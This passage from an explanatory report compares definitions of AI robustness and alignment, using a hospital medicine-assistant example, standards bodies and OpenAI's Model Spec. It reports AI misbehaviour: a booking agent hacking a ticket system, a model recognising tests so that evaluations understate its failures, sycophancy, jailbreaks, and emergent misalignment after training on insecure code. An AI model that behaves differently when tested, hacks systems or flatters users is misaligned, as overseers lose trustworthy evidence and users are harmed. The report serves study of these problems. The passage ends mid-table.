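| Cautious version, harmful | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The cautious version still has 1% in the last column because the eleven versions of each question include the correctly spelled one. It isn't robust by the ISO/IEC test, because its performance drops by 94 points when patients misspell their questions. It looks more robust than the original system by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the original's harmful answers rise from 1% to 3% under ordinary misspelling and to 12% in the worst case.

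| Source | What must hold up | Is the cautious version robust against misspelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of 2010, in SEBoK | Correct functioning | Yes, if a misspelled question counts as an invalid input that it should reject |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 | Level of performance | No, unless a refusal leads to someone who can answer |
| Recital 75, in AESIA | Avoidance of harmful or undesirable behaviour | Yes, if interrupting the service is safe |
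| Bengio and colleagues | Safe behaviour | Yes, if refusals do little harm |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues | Intended behaviour | Only if its developers intended the refusals |

The last two rows show that safe behaviour and intended behaviour can differ. If a programmer made the assistant refuse by mistake, its behaviour would be safe but not intended. A criminal could also build a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails under all conditions, as intended, and it would be unsafe.

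Refusals can also cause harm. A patient who types "took to many parasetamol" may need urgent treatment. If 2% of the misspelled questions concerned emergencies, and half of those patients waited instead of calling for help, refusals would harm 1% of the people who misspelled a question. That is still better than the original version's 3%, but the table listed it as zero. A safety-based measure of robustness that leaves out harm from refusals will favour systems that do nothing.

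The ISO/IEC draft could bring the two families closer because it allows robustness to be achieved by organisational means, such as handing control to an operator when the system detects unusual conditions. Suppose the assistant passes each question it refuses to a pharmacist, who answers 95% of them correctly. Patients then get right answers to 95% of their misspelled questions, so the service as a whole maintains its performance even though the software alone does not. An assessor would then mainly test whether the assistant recognises the questions it should pass on. When no pharmacist is available, such as at night, the cautious version may still be safe, but it is not much use.

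### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no system is robust without qualification. They start from the common intuition that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output. To apply it, someone has to decide which changes count as small and which output matters. They then consider a fuller definition, in which a robust model performs similarly with and without some kinds of small disturbance. Someone still has to decide which disturbances count, which measure of performance to use and how similar the results must be. These choices depend on where and why people use the system, so a system can be robust in one setting and not in another.

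Their first question is "robustness of what". A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it also blocks some good ones. A shop that uses cameras to detect thieves may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most thieves, even if it also raises some false alarms. Bad lighting could reduce the system's recall and leave its precision unchanged, so it might be robust in precision but not in recall.

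They then ask "robustness to what". Protection against adversarial inputs is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus. The use, the data and the type of model determine which disturbances are relevant.

Their main example is a pair of studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images. Both reported AUROC, a score for how well a model separates sick from healthy cases, before and after a disturbance.

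- In a study of kidney cancer, researchers tested the model on tissue images that they had deliberately altered, using six methods at three strengths each.
- In a study of tuberculosis, researchers trained the model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States as well.

These cases show that tests of robustness differ even between similar systems, but they are weaker evidence that robustness itself differs. Both studies checked whether AUROC held up, and a hospital buying either product would want to know how it performed on altered images and on foreign patients, even though the kidney study did not test the latter. Tamponi and colleagues' case rests more on the argument that any claim of robustness leaves details to be specified. That argument is sound, since calling a system "robust" without those details is like calling a watch "waterproof"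 without giving a depth.

They answer "robustness of what" only in terms of performance, which they take to mean how well a system does its intended task. But the question also applies to the family of definitions based on safe behaviour. An assessor can ask whether the rate of harmful answers stays low, just as she can ask whether accuracy stays high. Seen this way, the two families give different answers to the same question, and a hospital could require both kinds of robustness. Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the paper, was also a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines robustness as safe behaviour.

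### "Under any circumstances"

No useful system could meet the ISO/IEC definition if it is read literally, because no engineering can restore performance when the input has lost the necessary information. An image model cannot find a tumour in a completely black picture, and the hospital assistant cannot answer a question that arrives as an empty message. Only programs that perform equally badly on every input would meet the definition, like the one that always refers patients to a pharmacist.

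ISO/IEC do not apply the phrase literally either. The 2021 report begins its procedure with a statement of robustness goals, including the question "To what degree is the system required to be robust?" The 2025 draft requires an organisation to document the system's intended domain, meaning the range of inputs it is for, and to state which of two properties it is testing:

- **In-domain robustness** concerns unusual conditions within the intended use. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, these include background noise and English technical terms.
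- **Out-of-domain robustness** concerns conditions outside it, such as Austrian German. It also covers familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. If the intended users are half men and half women, a setting where 80% are men can produce a different level of performance.

So the standards already contain most of what Tamponi and colleagues ask for, but in the procedure rather than the definition. This matters when someone uses the word "robustness" without describing the procedure. A supplier could truthfully report that its assistant had passed a robustness assessment even if the assessment covered only typing errors and allowed accuracy to fall by 10 points. The hospital could check a longer claim, such as "Accuracy falls by no more than 10 points when patients make typing errors."

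The draft leaves the choice of threshold largely to the organisation, which must base it on the task, the context and good practice. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a supplier from moving it after seeing the results, but not from choosing one that is easy to meet.

### Robustness, reliability and resilience

Bengio and colleagues define **reliability** as a system consistently doing its intended job "under the conditions for which it was designed". Robustness concerns less ordinary conditions. By these definitions, a system can be reliable without being robust. The hospital assistant, for example, is reliable if it answers ordinary questions correctly day after day, but it isn't robust if it fails under less ordinary conditions.

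ISO/IEC 25059, unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, treats robustness as part of reliability. If the assistant fails on misspelled questions, it can still be called fully reliable under the report's definitions but not under the standard's. A buyer can therefore expect more of a system described as "reliable" in a document that follows the standard.

**Resilience** usually includes recovery. Bengio and colleagues apply it to society, as the ability to absorb shocks and harms, adapt to them and recover. SEBoK applies it to engineered systems and calls robustness a basic attribute of resilience. If the assistant fails one morning and pharmacists take over by telephone until it works again, the hospital has been resilient even though the assistant has not been robust. Article 15 blurs this distinction because its robustness requirements ask for systems that are "as resilient as possible".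 A company could argue that quick recovery satisfies this wording, even if its system fails often.

### The missing European standard

Harmonised standards should supply the details that Article 15 leaves out, and a company that follows these recognised standards is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues wrote that the bodies expected to finish by early 2026. The only international document on robustness that Europe had adopted was the general overview from 2021.

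The robustness standard has since changed number and is now further from completion. In December 2025, AESIA expected the main standard to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, gave that number to a draft on transparency and listed no robustness standard among the major European projects. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists separate projects on robustness (EN 18229-5) and accuracy, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Despite that start date, the committee may be carrying over earlier work under new numbers.

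The draft standard on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. AESIA's guide lists protection against adversarial attacks among the ways cybersecurity contributes to robustness. Companies may therefore have an official standard covering deliberate attacks before they have one covering typing errors and new groups of patients.

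Lawmakers have delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly so that companies would have the necessary standards first. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The original standards programme missed its deadline despite having almost two years, and the robustness project has about sixteen months before the earlier of the new dates.

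Even a finished standard may not tell a hospital what to test. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, and more detailed standards that list the likely disturbances in each field. A public collection of recommended tests would keep the detailed standards up to date. A standard for medical chatbots could then require every supplier to test how its chatbot handles misspelled drug names.

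Their proposal would make it harder for suppliers to choose easy tests, but committees that are already late with the first standards would have to write many more. The collection of tests looks more practical in the short term, since experts could add to it without waiting for a formal vote. Until a standard exists, each company has to decide what its system should be robust to and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. AESIA's guide can help with those decisions, but it is not legally binding, and a company that follows it is not presumed to have complied.

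## Alignment: with what, with whom, and in behaviour or in goals

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call a system robust if it keeps behaving "as intended", which leaves open whose intentions count. Definitions of **alignment** have the same gap, and it matters more there because the term refers to agreement with people. An aligned system does, or aims at, what people want from it. The definitions differ on what "want" covers, which people count, and whether to judge the system by its actions or its aims. **Misalignment** usually means the opposite, so its definitions vary in the same ways.

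### Instructions, intentions, interests and values

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one of the narrowest definitions in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. It defines an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this **intent alignment**. It concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. By the same reasoning, a hospital assistant that gives a wrong answer because its leaflet is out of date is mistaken but aligned.

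The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A better leaflet would correct the mistaken assistant, but it would not help with an assistant that was trying to do something else, and might even make that assistant more effective at it. Christiano accepted that "trying" and "what H wants" are unclear, and he counted clarifying the second phrase as part of the alignment problem.

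The philosopher Iason Gabriel did some of that work in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which separates six things a system could be aligned with. Suppose a patient has started taking a beta blocker, a heart medicine that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. It makes her dizzy, and she types "Tell me how to stop taking these tablets." Each of Gabriel's targets could lead to a different reply:

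| Target | The assistant does what… | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | Tells her to stop opening the packet |
| Expressed intentions | she means by her instruction | Explains how people come off the tablets safely |
| Revealed preferences | her past behaviour shows she prefers | Offers a call from a pharmacist, because she has accepted every such offer before |
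| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and well informed | Tells her that another medicine may not make her dizzy, and how to ask for it |
| Interests | is objectively best for her | Urges her to keep taking the tablets until a doctor has seen her |
| Values | is morally right, as she or her society defines it | Describes the risks honestly and respects her right to refuse treatment |

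None of the six targets is safe to adopt without limits. Literal obedience could put this patient in hospital. Revealed preferences are easier to measure than the others, but people often choose out of habit or without enough information. People also approve of answers that flatter them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe how training a chatbot to win users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions, which they link to mental health crises and suicides. An assistant that serves users' interests avoids flattery but may paternalistically overrule a patient who understands and accepts the risk.

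One technical response is the "assistance game", in which the system is not given the user's goals and has to infer them. In the patient's case, it might ask what is bothering her before it answers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that this is still difficult because people's preferences can be incomplete or can change, sometimes as a result of the conversation itself. If the patient has not decided whether she minds the dizziness more than the risk, the assistant has no settled preference to discover, and its questions may help to create one.

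Gabriel concluded that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Writers often call this broader aim **value alignment**, although some use that phrase for alignment of every kind.

Short definitions tend to mix these targets, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" can change what counts as aligned. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Safety?*, a university glossary entry, describes the aim as AI aligned with "human intentions and societal values", while Bengio and colleagues write "human intentions, values, or norms". If a landlord asks a chatbot for an advertisement that will put off foreign tenants, and the chatbot writes one, it has followed a human intention. That may be enough under Bengio and colleagues' wording, but not under Stanford HAI's if society values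 equal treatment.

### Developers, users, communities and society

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues allow alignment to refer to "developers, users, specific communities, or society as a whole", depending on the context, and they give the same list for misalignment. This matches how people use the word, but it also means that a system can be aligned and misaligned at once. The landlord's chatbot is both if the landlord is the user and society objects. Calling a model "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying with whom.

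Other definitions cover alignment with only one party. The one that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe as common refers to an AI's "human creators or operators". A hospital patient who uses an AI assistant did not create it, and it is unclear whether typing a question makes her its operator. If it doesn't, the assistant could ignore her wishes and still count as aligned under this definition.

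**Pluralistic alignment** is an attempt to serve many people who disagree. Bengio and colleagues define it as an approach that tries to "represent and balance different, and sometimes conflicting, preferences" across groups. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. If somebody asks whether a terminally ill patient should be able to end his life with a doctor's help, a model could respond in any of these ways:

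- It sets out the range of reasonable answers in a single reply.
- It answers from a particular point of view, such as a Catholic or a secular one, when the user asks for that.
- It gives different answers on different occasions, in the same proportions as a chosen population. If 70% of that population says yes, so does the model 70% of the time.

The third version is useful for simulating an opinion survey but poorly suited to advising a patient, who would get a randomly chosen answer.

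Sometimes a system must do one thing for everybody, and then it needs a rule for combining preferences. Suppose the hospital asks its patients when the assistant should mention a rare but serious side effect. The options are always (A), only when asked (B), or never, leaving it to a pharmacist (C). Three groups of equal size rank them:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
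| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the patients prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option the hospital picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and more data about patients' preferences would not remove it. The hospital has to choose a procedure for deciding, and that choice affects which patients get their way.

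Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call human disagreement over how AI should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", but they add that institutions have accepted ways of dealing with disagreement, such as voting, and that AI developers could build similar ones. They also warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing preferences distracts from systematic bias and unequal power over AI.

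That warning draws on research in AI ethics, where alignment is mainly a question of whose interests a system serves. Pratyusha Kalluri, whom Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. From this point of view, the hospital's survey starts too late, because the hospital has already decided to replace some conversations with a chatbot before patients rank the three options. Even a perfectly conducted vote would not show whether patients wanted the chatbot at all, and the people who lose most from that decision may not be among those who answer surveys.

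The chapter on value alignment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) considers four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It defines an assistant as misaligned if the assistant disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. A shopping assistant that steers people towards its maker's products is misaligned even if its maker intended this, because it favours the developer over the user. An assistant that helps a user to harass a neighbour favours the user over society. The definition covers failures that intent alignment misses when the operator's intentions are the problem. Its weak point is the word "disproportionately", since a company is entitled to some profit and a user to some privacy, and people who disagree about how much will also disagree about which assistants are aligned.

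### Behaviour or goals

Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does too, describing misalignment as pursuing "a goal that is different from human intentions". In its example, someone asks an AI to book cinema tickets, and the AI hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. The AI pursued the goal of getting seats, but the person wanted to buy seats that were still available.

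A system may also have learned the wrong goal without showing it. Bengio and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**. The learned goal fits every situation in training but leads to the wrong behaviour in new ones. Suppose patients in the hospital's training data always rated accurate answers highly. An assistant that aimed at accuracy and one that aimed at high ratings would have behaved identically in training. They would differ only when a patient wanted to hear something false, for example that she could drink with her antibiotics.

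Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give the main argument for leaving goals out. Under the common definition, an AI is aligned when its "goals, values, and behaviours" match what people intended. But scientists still largely do not know which coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, research therefore deals only with behaviour, and much of it uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the document, had the same glossary entry, including the remark that the emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

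Song and colleagues also report evidence for this caution, finding that different evaluations of an AI system's values can produce very different results because of simple features of the experiment. If a model ranks honesty above kindness but reverses the ranking when the options are reordered, the claim that "this model values honesty" may reflect the questionnaire's design more than the model's values. Behaviour is easier to check, because two testers who read the same reply can usually agree on whether it told a patient to double her dose.

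Testers observe only some of a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. The model's output often included statements that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was really aligned.

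Invented figures for the hospital show how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant gives 5 dangerous answers to 5,000 test questions, or 0.1%. If patients' questions resemble the test questions and the assistant treats both alike, the hospital should expect about ten dangerous answers in a month with 10,000 questions. Now suppose the assistant recognises 90% of the test questions as tests and answers all of those safely. All five failures then came from the 500 questions that it did not recognise. If r is the share of tests it recognises, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is

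observed rate ÷ (1 − r) = 0.1% ÷ 0.1 = 1%

The hospital should then expect about 100 dangerous answers a month. If the assistant recognised every test, the observed rate would be zero and would give no information about its behaviour on the wards. The hospital usually doesn't know r either, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so recognition alone does not prove misalignment. Apollo concluded only that the tests could not settle whether the model was misaligned. That is still enough to show that "it behaved as intended" is weaker evidence of alignment than it sounds.

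Between the definitions based on behaviour and those based on goals is one from Bengio and colleagues, who define alignment as a system's "propensity" to use its capabilities in line with what people intend or value. A propensity is a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain conditions, including untested ones. An assistant that is careful in tests but careless on the wards has a bad propensity, whether or not it has anything we should call a goal. This definition keeps what matters in the goal-based ones without depending on an unfinished science of machine goals. However, nobody can observe a propensity directly, so any claim about one is an inference from a sample of behaviour or from the model's internal workings.

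Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also need something like this reading, because they call for tests that would still work on a model that tries to "conceal misalignment". If alignment were only observed behaviour, a model that behaved well whenever anybody was watching would have no misalignment to conceal. They are also willing to look inside a model when they discuss honesty. They define dishonesty as asserting the contrary of what a system internally "believes", where researchers can work that out. The same approach could one day work for goals, and their reason for setting goals aside would then no longer apply. Until then, the behavioural definition is more practical, provided its users remember that it also covers behaviour outside the test.

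### Six short definitions compared

Industry and university glossaries also mostly define alignment in terms of behaviour, but they differ on what AI should be aligned with and with whom. The AI Alliance gives its own definition and one from EleutherAI, a research group. The *AI Literacy Glossary* comes from MIDAS, an institute at the University of Michigan.

| Source | With what | With whom | In what |
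|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues (international report) | "human intentions, values, or norms" | Developers, users, communities or society, depending on context | Propensity to use capabilities |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (research consensus) | "intended behaviour, goals, and values" | Not stated in the entry | All three, with the emphasis on behaviour |
| AI Alliance (industry) | "objectives", including quality, usefulness and safety | End users and service providers | Outputs and behaviour |
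| EleutherAI, as quoted by the AI Alliance | "human values and goals" | Humans in general | Behaviour |
| MIDAS (university) | "intended goals, values, or policies" | Not stated | Behaviour |
| Dragan and colleagues (developer) | "human intentions" | Humans in general | The goal pursued |

Definitions of alignment differ in whose goals they refer to. The MIDAS definition requires the model's behaviour to match people's goals, while the definition of Dragan and colleagues refers to the AI's goal. Two people could therefore agree that alignment "is about goals" when one means people's goals and the other means the AI's.

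The AI Alliance's definition is the furthest from Christiano's. It includes factual correctness, so an assistant that gives a wrong answer because of an old leaflet is to that extent misaligned, and so is a programming assistant that writes buggy code. This makes sense for firms that test products, since their customers don't care why an answer was wrong. But "misaligned" then covers both a typo in a program and a deliberate attempt to evade control, and a count of misaligned outputs would mix the two.

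The entries also differ on whether alignment comes in degrees. MIDAS defines it as "the extent to which" behaviour matches a standard, and the AI Alliance as "how well" it does, so under both definitions a model can be partly aligned. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues instead define alignment as the work of creating or changing an AI.

### OpenAI's working definition

A developer has to answer these questions, because training a model means choosing how it should behave. OpenAI publishes its answers in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the update of 29 October 2026, it organised the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation and describes it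 as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

On Gabriel's list, this lies somewhere between expressed intentions and informed preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions, because they increasingly meet situations that the instructions do not address. The Spec also limits how far they may go, in a passage quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The passage rejects following instructions only literally, which fails people in cases they did not foresee, but it also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model should therefore point out overlooked consequences and help the person to reflect, but it should not treat its guess about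 what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. For example, it can mention that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

The Spec defines whom the model should be aligned with through a ranking called the chain of command. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, gives the order as OpenAI, then developers who build products on the model, then users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, but not the rules at the top level. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also had a chain of command, and Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

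Society has no place of its own in this ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to a view of what is good for society, OpenAI argues, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason not to let a chatbot overrule its users whenever it disapproves of them, but the company is still not neutral, because it writes the rules that nobody else can override and ranks developers' instructions above users'. Researchers in AI ethics would call that ranking a decision about whose interests come first.

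The update shifts the emphasis from goals towards behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, the previous Spec listed "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate sources of risk, and the new one combines them as failures that originate with the model. He would keep them apart, and Christiano's argument supports him, since a model that misreads a request needs a different repair from one that pursues something else. The new version also has a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. A model that followed this rule would be less likely to act recklessly when it thought nothing was at stake, but it is hard to establish with a test whether a model follows the rule outside tests.

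OpenAI measures alignment with the Spec as a rate of compliance. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, all judged against earlier versions of the Spec. Compliance has risen since GPT-4o, though not with every release. The rates are less informative about danger, because the evaluation also covers personality and tone, so a model could lose as many points for being too chatty as for giving harmful advice. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

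### A patient, a hospital and a developer

The patient with the beta blocker is not the only person with a stake in the reply. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists are overworked, so it has told the assistant to answer from the leaflet and to offer a call only in an emergency. Suppose also that the company that developed the model earns money for every message, and has trained it to keep conversations going. The assistant could give any of four replies:

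- **Instructions for stopping:** it explains how to come off the tablets, which is what the patient asked for.
- **The leaflet:** it repeats the line "Do not stop without medical advice" and ends the conversation, as the hospital wants.
- **Friendly questions:** it asks about the dizziness, then about her sleep, then about her diet, as the company wants.
- **A pharmacist:** it warns her that stopping suddenly is dangerous and puts her through to somebody who can arrange a different medicine. This is probably best for her health.

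The definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Which reply is aligned? |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | Any reply that is an honest attempt to do what the operator wants; the leaflet is the likeliest if the hospital is the operator |
| Bengio and colleagues | Any of the four, depending on whose intentions or values count |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, working definition | The leaflet if the hospital's intentions count, or the friendly questions if the company's do |
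| AI Alliance | None fully, because the patient's objectives and the hospital's conflict |
| MIDAS | The leaflet by the hospital's policy, but the pharmacist by its value of protecting patients |
| Dragan and colleagues | The reply alone cannot show this, because it depends on the goal behind it |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Probably the pharmacist; the friendly questions favour the developer over the user |
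| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2026 | The leaflet's warning with a fuller explanation, and possibly the pharmacist |

In the last row, the hospital is what OpenAI calls the "developer", a firm that builds a product on its model, and the patient is the user. The hospital's instructions therefore outrank hers, and the assistant should not explain how to stop taking her heart medicine if the hospital has forbidden it. But under the Spec, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and its approach to unforeseen cases applies to developers' instructions as well as users'. A hospital that restricted calls to save its pharmacists' time probably did not want a patient to stop a heart medicine on her own, so the assistant could reasonably treat her message as the kind of emergency the hospital had in mind. Offering the call would be harder to justify if the hospital had considered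 this exact case and ruled it out, unless one of OpenAI's own safety rules applied.

The friendly questions are the hardest case for definitions based on intentions, because in every conversation the assistant does what its maker intended, yet the patient gets neither an answer nor a warning. If the hospital's contract required only "an aligned model", the company could claim to have supplied one. It could not make that claim if the contract set the patient's health as the standard and required evidence from real conversations as well as tests.

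## Cases that test the border between robustness and alignment

The Singapore consensus document defines both robustness and alignment by whether a system behaves as intended, so under its definitions every failure of robustness is also a failure of alignment. Other definitions overlap less, because some concern performance or harm and others concern goals. Three kinds of failure show these differences.

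### A chatbot persuaded to give harmful answers

The Singapore document treats a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with a crime as a lack of robustness. But the chatbot is also misaligned by the document's working definition, because the developer did not intend the answer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes robustness part of alignment by requiring an aligned system to stay compatible with human values "under worst-case, adversarial, and distribution-shift conditions". By that standard, the chatbot was never aligned, even if it refused every plainly worded request.

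Under Christiano's definition, whether the chatbot is aligned depends on who the operator is. If the operator is the user, the chatbot is aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted. If the operator is the developer, we would have to know what the chatbot was trying to do, which we can't infer from a harmful answer alone.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, sorts risks mainly by who has bad intentions. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper treats a chatbot that a user has persuaded to cause harm as a case of misuse, with remedies that include training the model to resist such persuasion, monitoring for suspicious users and limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted customers. However, it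 uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias, so the same chatbot might also count as misaligned. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap and suggests combining the remedies when they do.

Training may also have given the chatbot the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture of this kind about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that competently answered questions about committing crimes, though its developers had not intended it to. The model may have learned to help with everything, when its developers wanted it to help within limits. If so, blocking particular wordings would not correct the goal, and the model would need more training on cases where being helpful and being harmless conflict. This is speculation about one model, but researchers have deliberately produced the same kind of failure in simpler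 systems.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, an arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still navigated competently to the end of the level.

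The researchers made the end wall passable to find out what the agent had learned. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall or the coin. In another game, an agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it was offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent had no way to tell from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered.

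These agents had **robust capability**, meaning that they stayed competent when conditions changed, but they lacked **robust alignment** because they did not keep the intended goal. Leike and colleagues' lava agents lacked robust capability.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to tell these failures apart. It compares how probable an agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed routine with no goal. In a small maze, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a 0.07 probability. The test is impractical for large systems because the calculation has to cover all the goals they might have.

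The distinction affects the remedy because an agent that gets stuck needs more skill, but more skill can make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating them. If the ratings are biased, better predictions help it pursue the wrong goal.

More varied training can correct the goal itself. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a small share may not be enough. Their example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the cheese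 is somewhere else, and suppose training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average, so training can accept it whenever

α ≤ ε

If 1% of training levels have the cheese elsewhere and training tolerates a 2% shortfall in performance, the mouse may never learn to look for cheese. In experiments with three such games, agents given standard training learned the intended goal only when levels that distinguish it from the unintended one made up about 10% of training levels in two games and 1% in the third.

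Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses **regret**, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A second program looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. For a mouse that only runs to corners, regret is high when the cheese is elsewhere. Every version of the method worked in the corner game when 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corners. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare cases, which is hard to guarantee for a chatbot.

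### Flawed code and broad misbehaviour

**Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow, flawed task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They describe the original data as 6,000 requests for Python code, with replies containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and the replies did not mention. After fine-tuning (further training) on this data, GPT-4o praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

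Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group of models misbehaved broadly in their tests. The researchers suggested that the model trained without such a purpose had learned from the apparent malice of the replies, because a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for writing the same code.

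Other training data can have the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects, respectively, with 1,344 answers from each model. Harmless data may also cause misalignment, but at a much lower rate. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a rate of 5.9% after training on harmless aesthetic preferences. The two papers used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

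A high rate of bad behaviour could also mean that the model has become less competent or more willing to obey harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training, and excludes loss of capability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, and counts refusals and incoherent answers separately. Control models trained on good answers hardly misbehaved when given the same prompts. This distinguishes emergent misalignment from the case of the persuaded chatbot, where the prompts themselves cause the misbehaviour.

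The most important follow-up of 2026 concerns remedies. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that such remedies can hide the problem. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual test questions, with and without an instruction to answer in a coding template. With 20% insecure code in the mix, the rates of misaligned answers were:

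| Model | Ordinary questions | Same questions with the coding template |
|---|---|---|
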